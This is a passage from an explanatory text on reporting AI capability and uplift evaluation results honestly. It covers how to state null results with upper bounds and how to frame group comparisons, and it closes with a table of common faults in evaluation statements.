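The summary should therefore keep the count and the bound together. It could say, "The model failed all 60 attempts at this exercise. That suggests it succeeds less than about one time in 20, but not that it never will." This is hardly longer than the misleading version. For comparisons between groups, OES suggests giving the ordinary outcome first, then the change. For the uplift trial, the summary could say, "Without the model, 20 in 100 novices finished. The model might help up to 14 more in every 100 finish."

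Evaluators can also guard against other people's summaries misrepresenting their findings. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind. McCaslin and colleagues require all the information to be in one document because readers may miss a limitation published elsewhere.

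Most faults in a statement are visible without access to the data:

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Absence claimed from a null result | "No effect", "unable" or "cannot", with no upper bound |
| Detection limit used as an upper bound | The largest effect "still possible" comes from a power calculation |
| Wrong trial unit | More trials than people, questions or separate attack campaigns |
| Missing scale | "Meaningful" or "substantial" without a number |
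| Threshold chosen after the data | A margin just outside the interval, with no earlier date or independent source |
| Procedure never shown to work | No run on a case known to have the effect |
| Weak elicitation | No stated budget, or scores still rising at the largest budget |
| Selected outcome | One bound in the summary but many outcomes in the methods |
| Null results counted as votes | "Four studies found nothing", with no combined estimate |
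| Expired bound | A version or test date that doesn't match the model in use |
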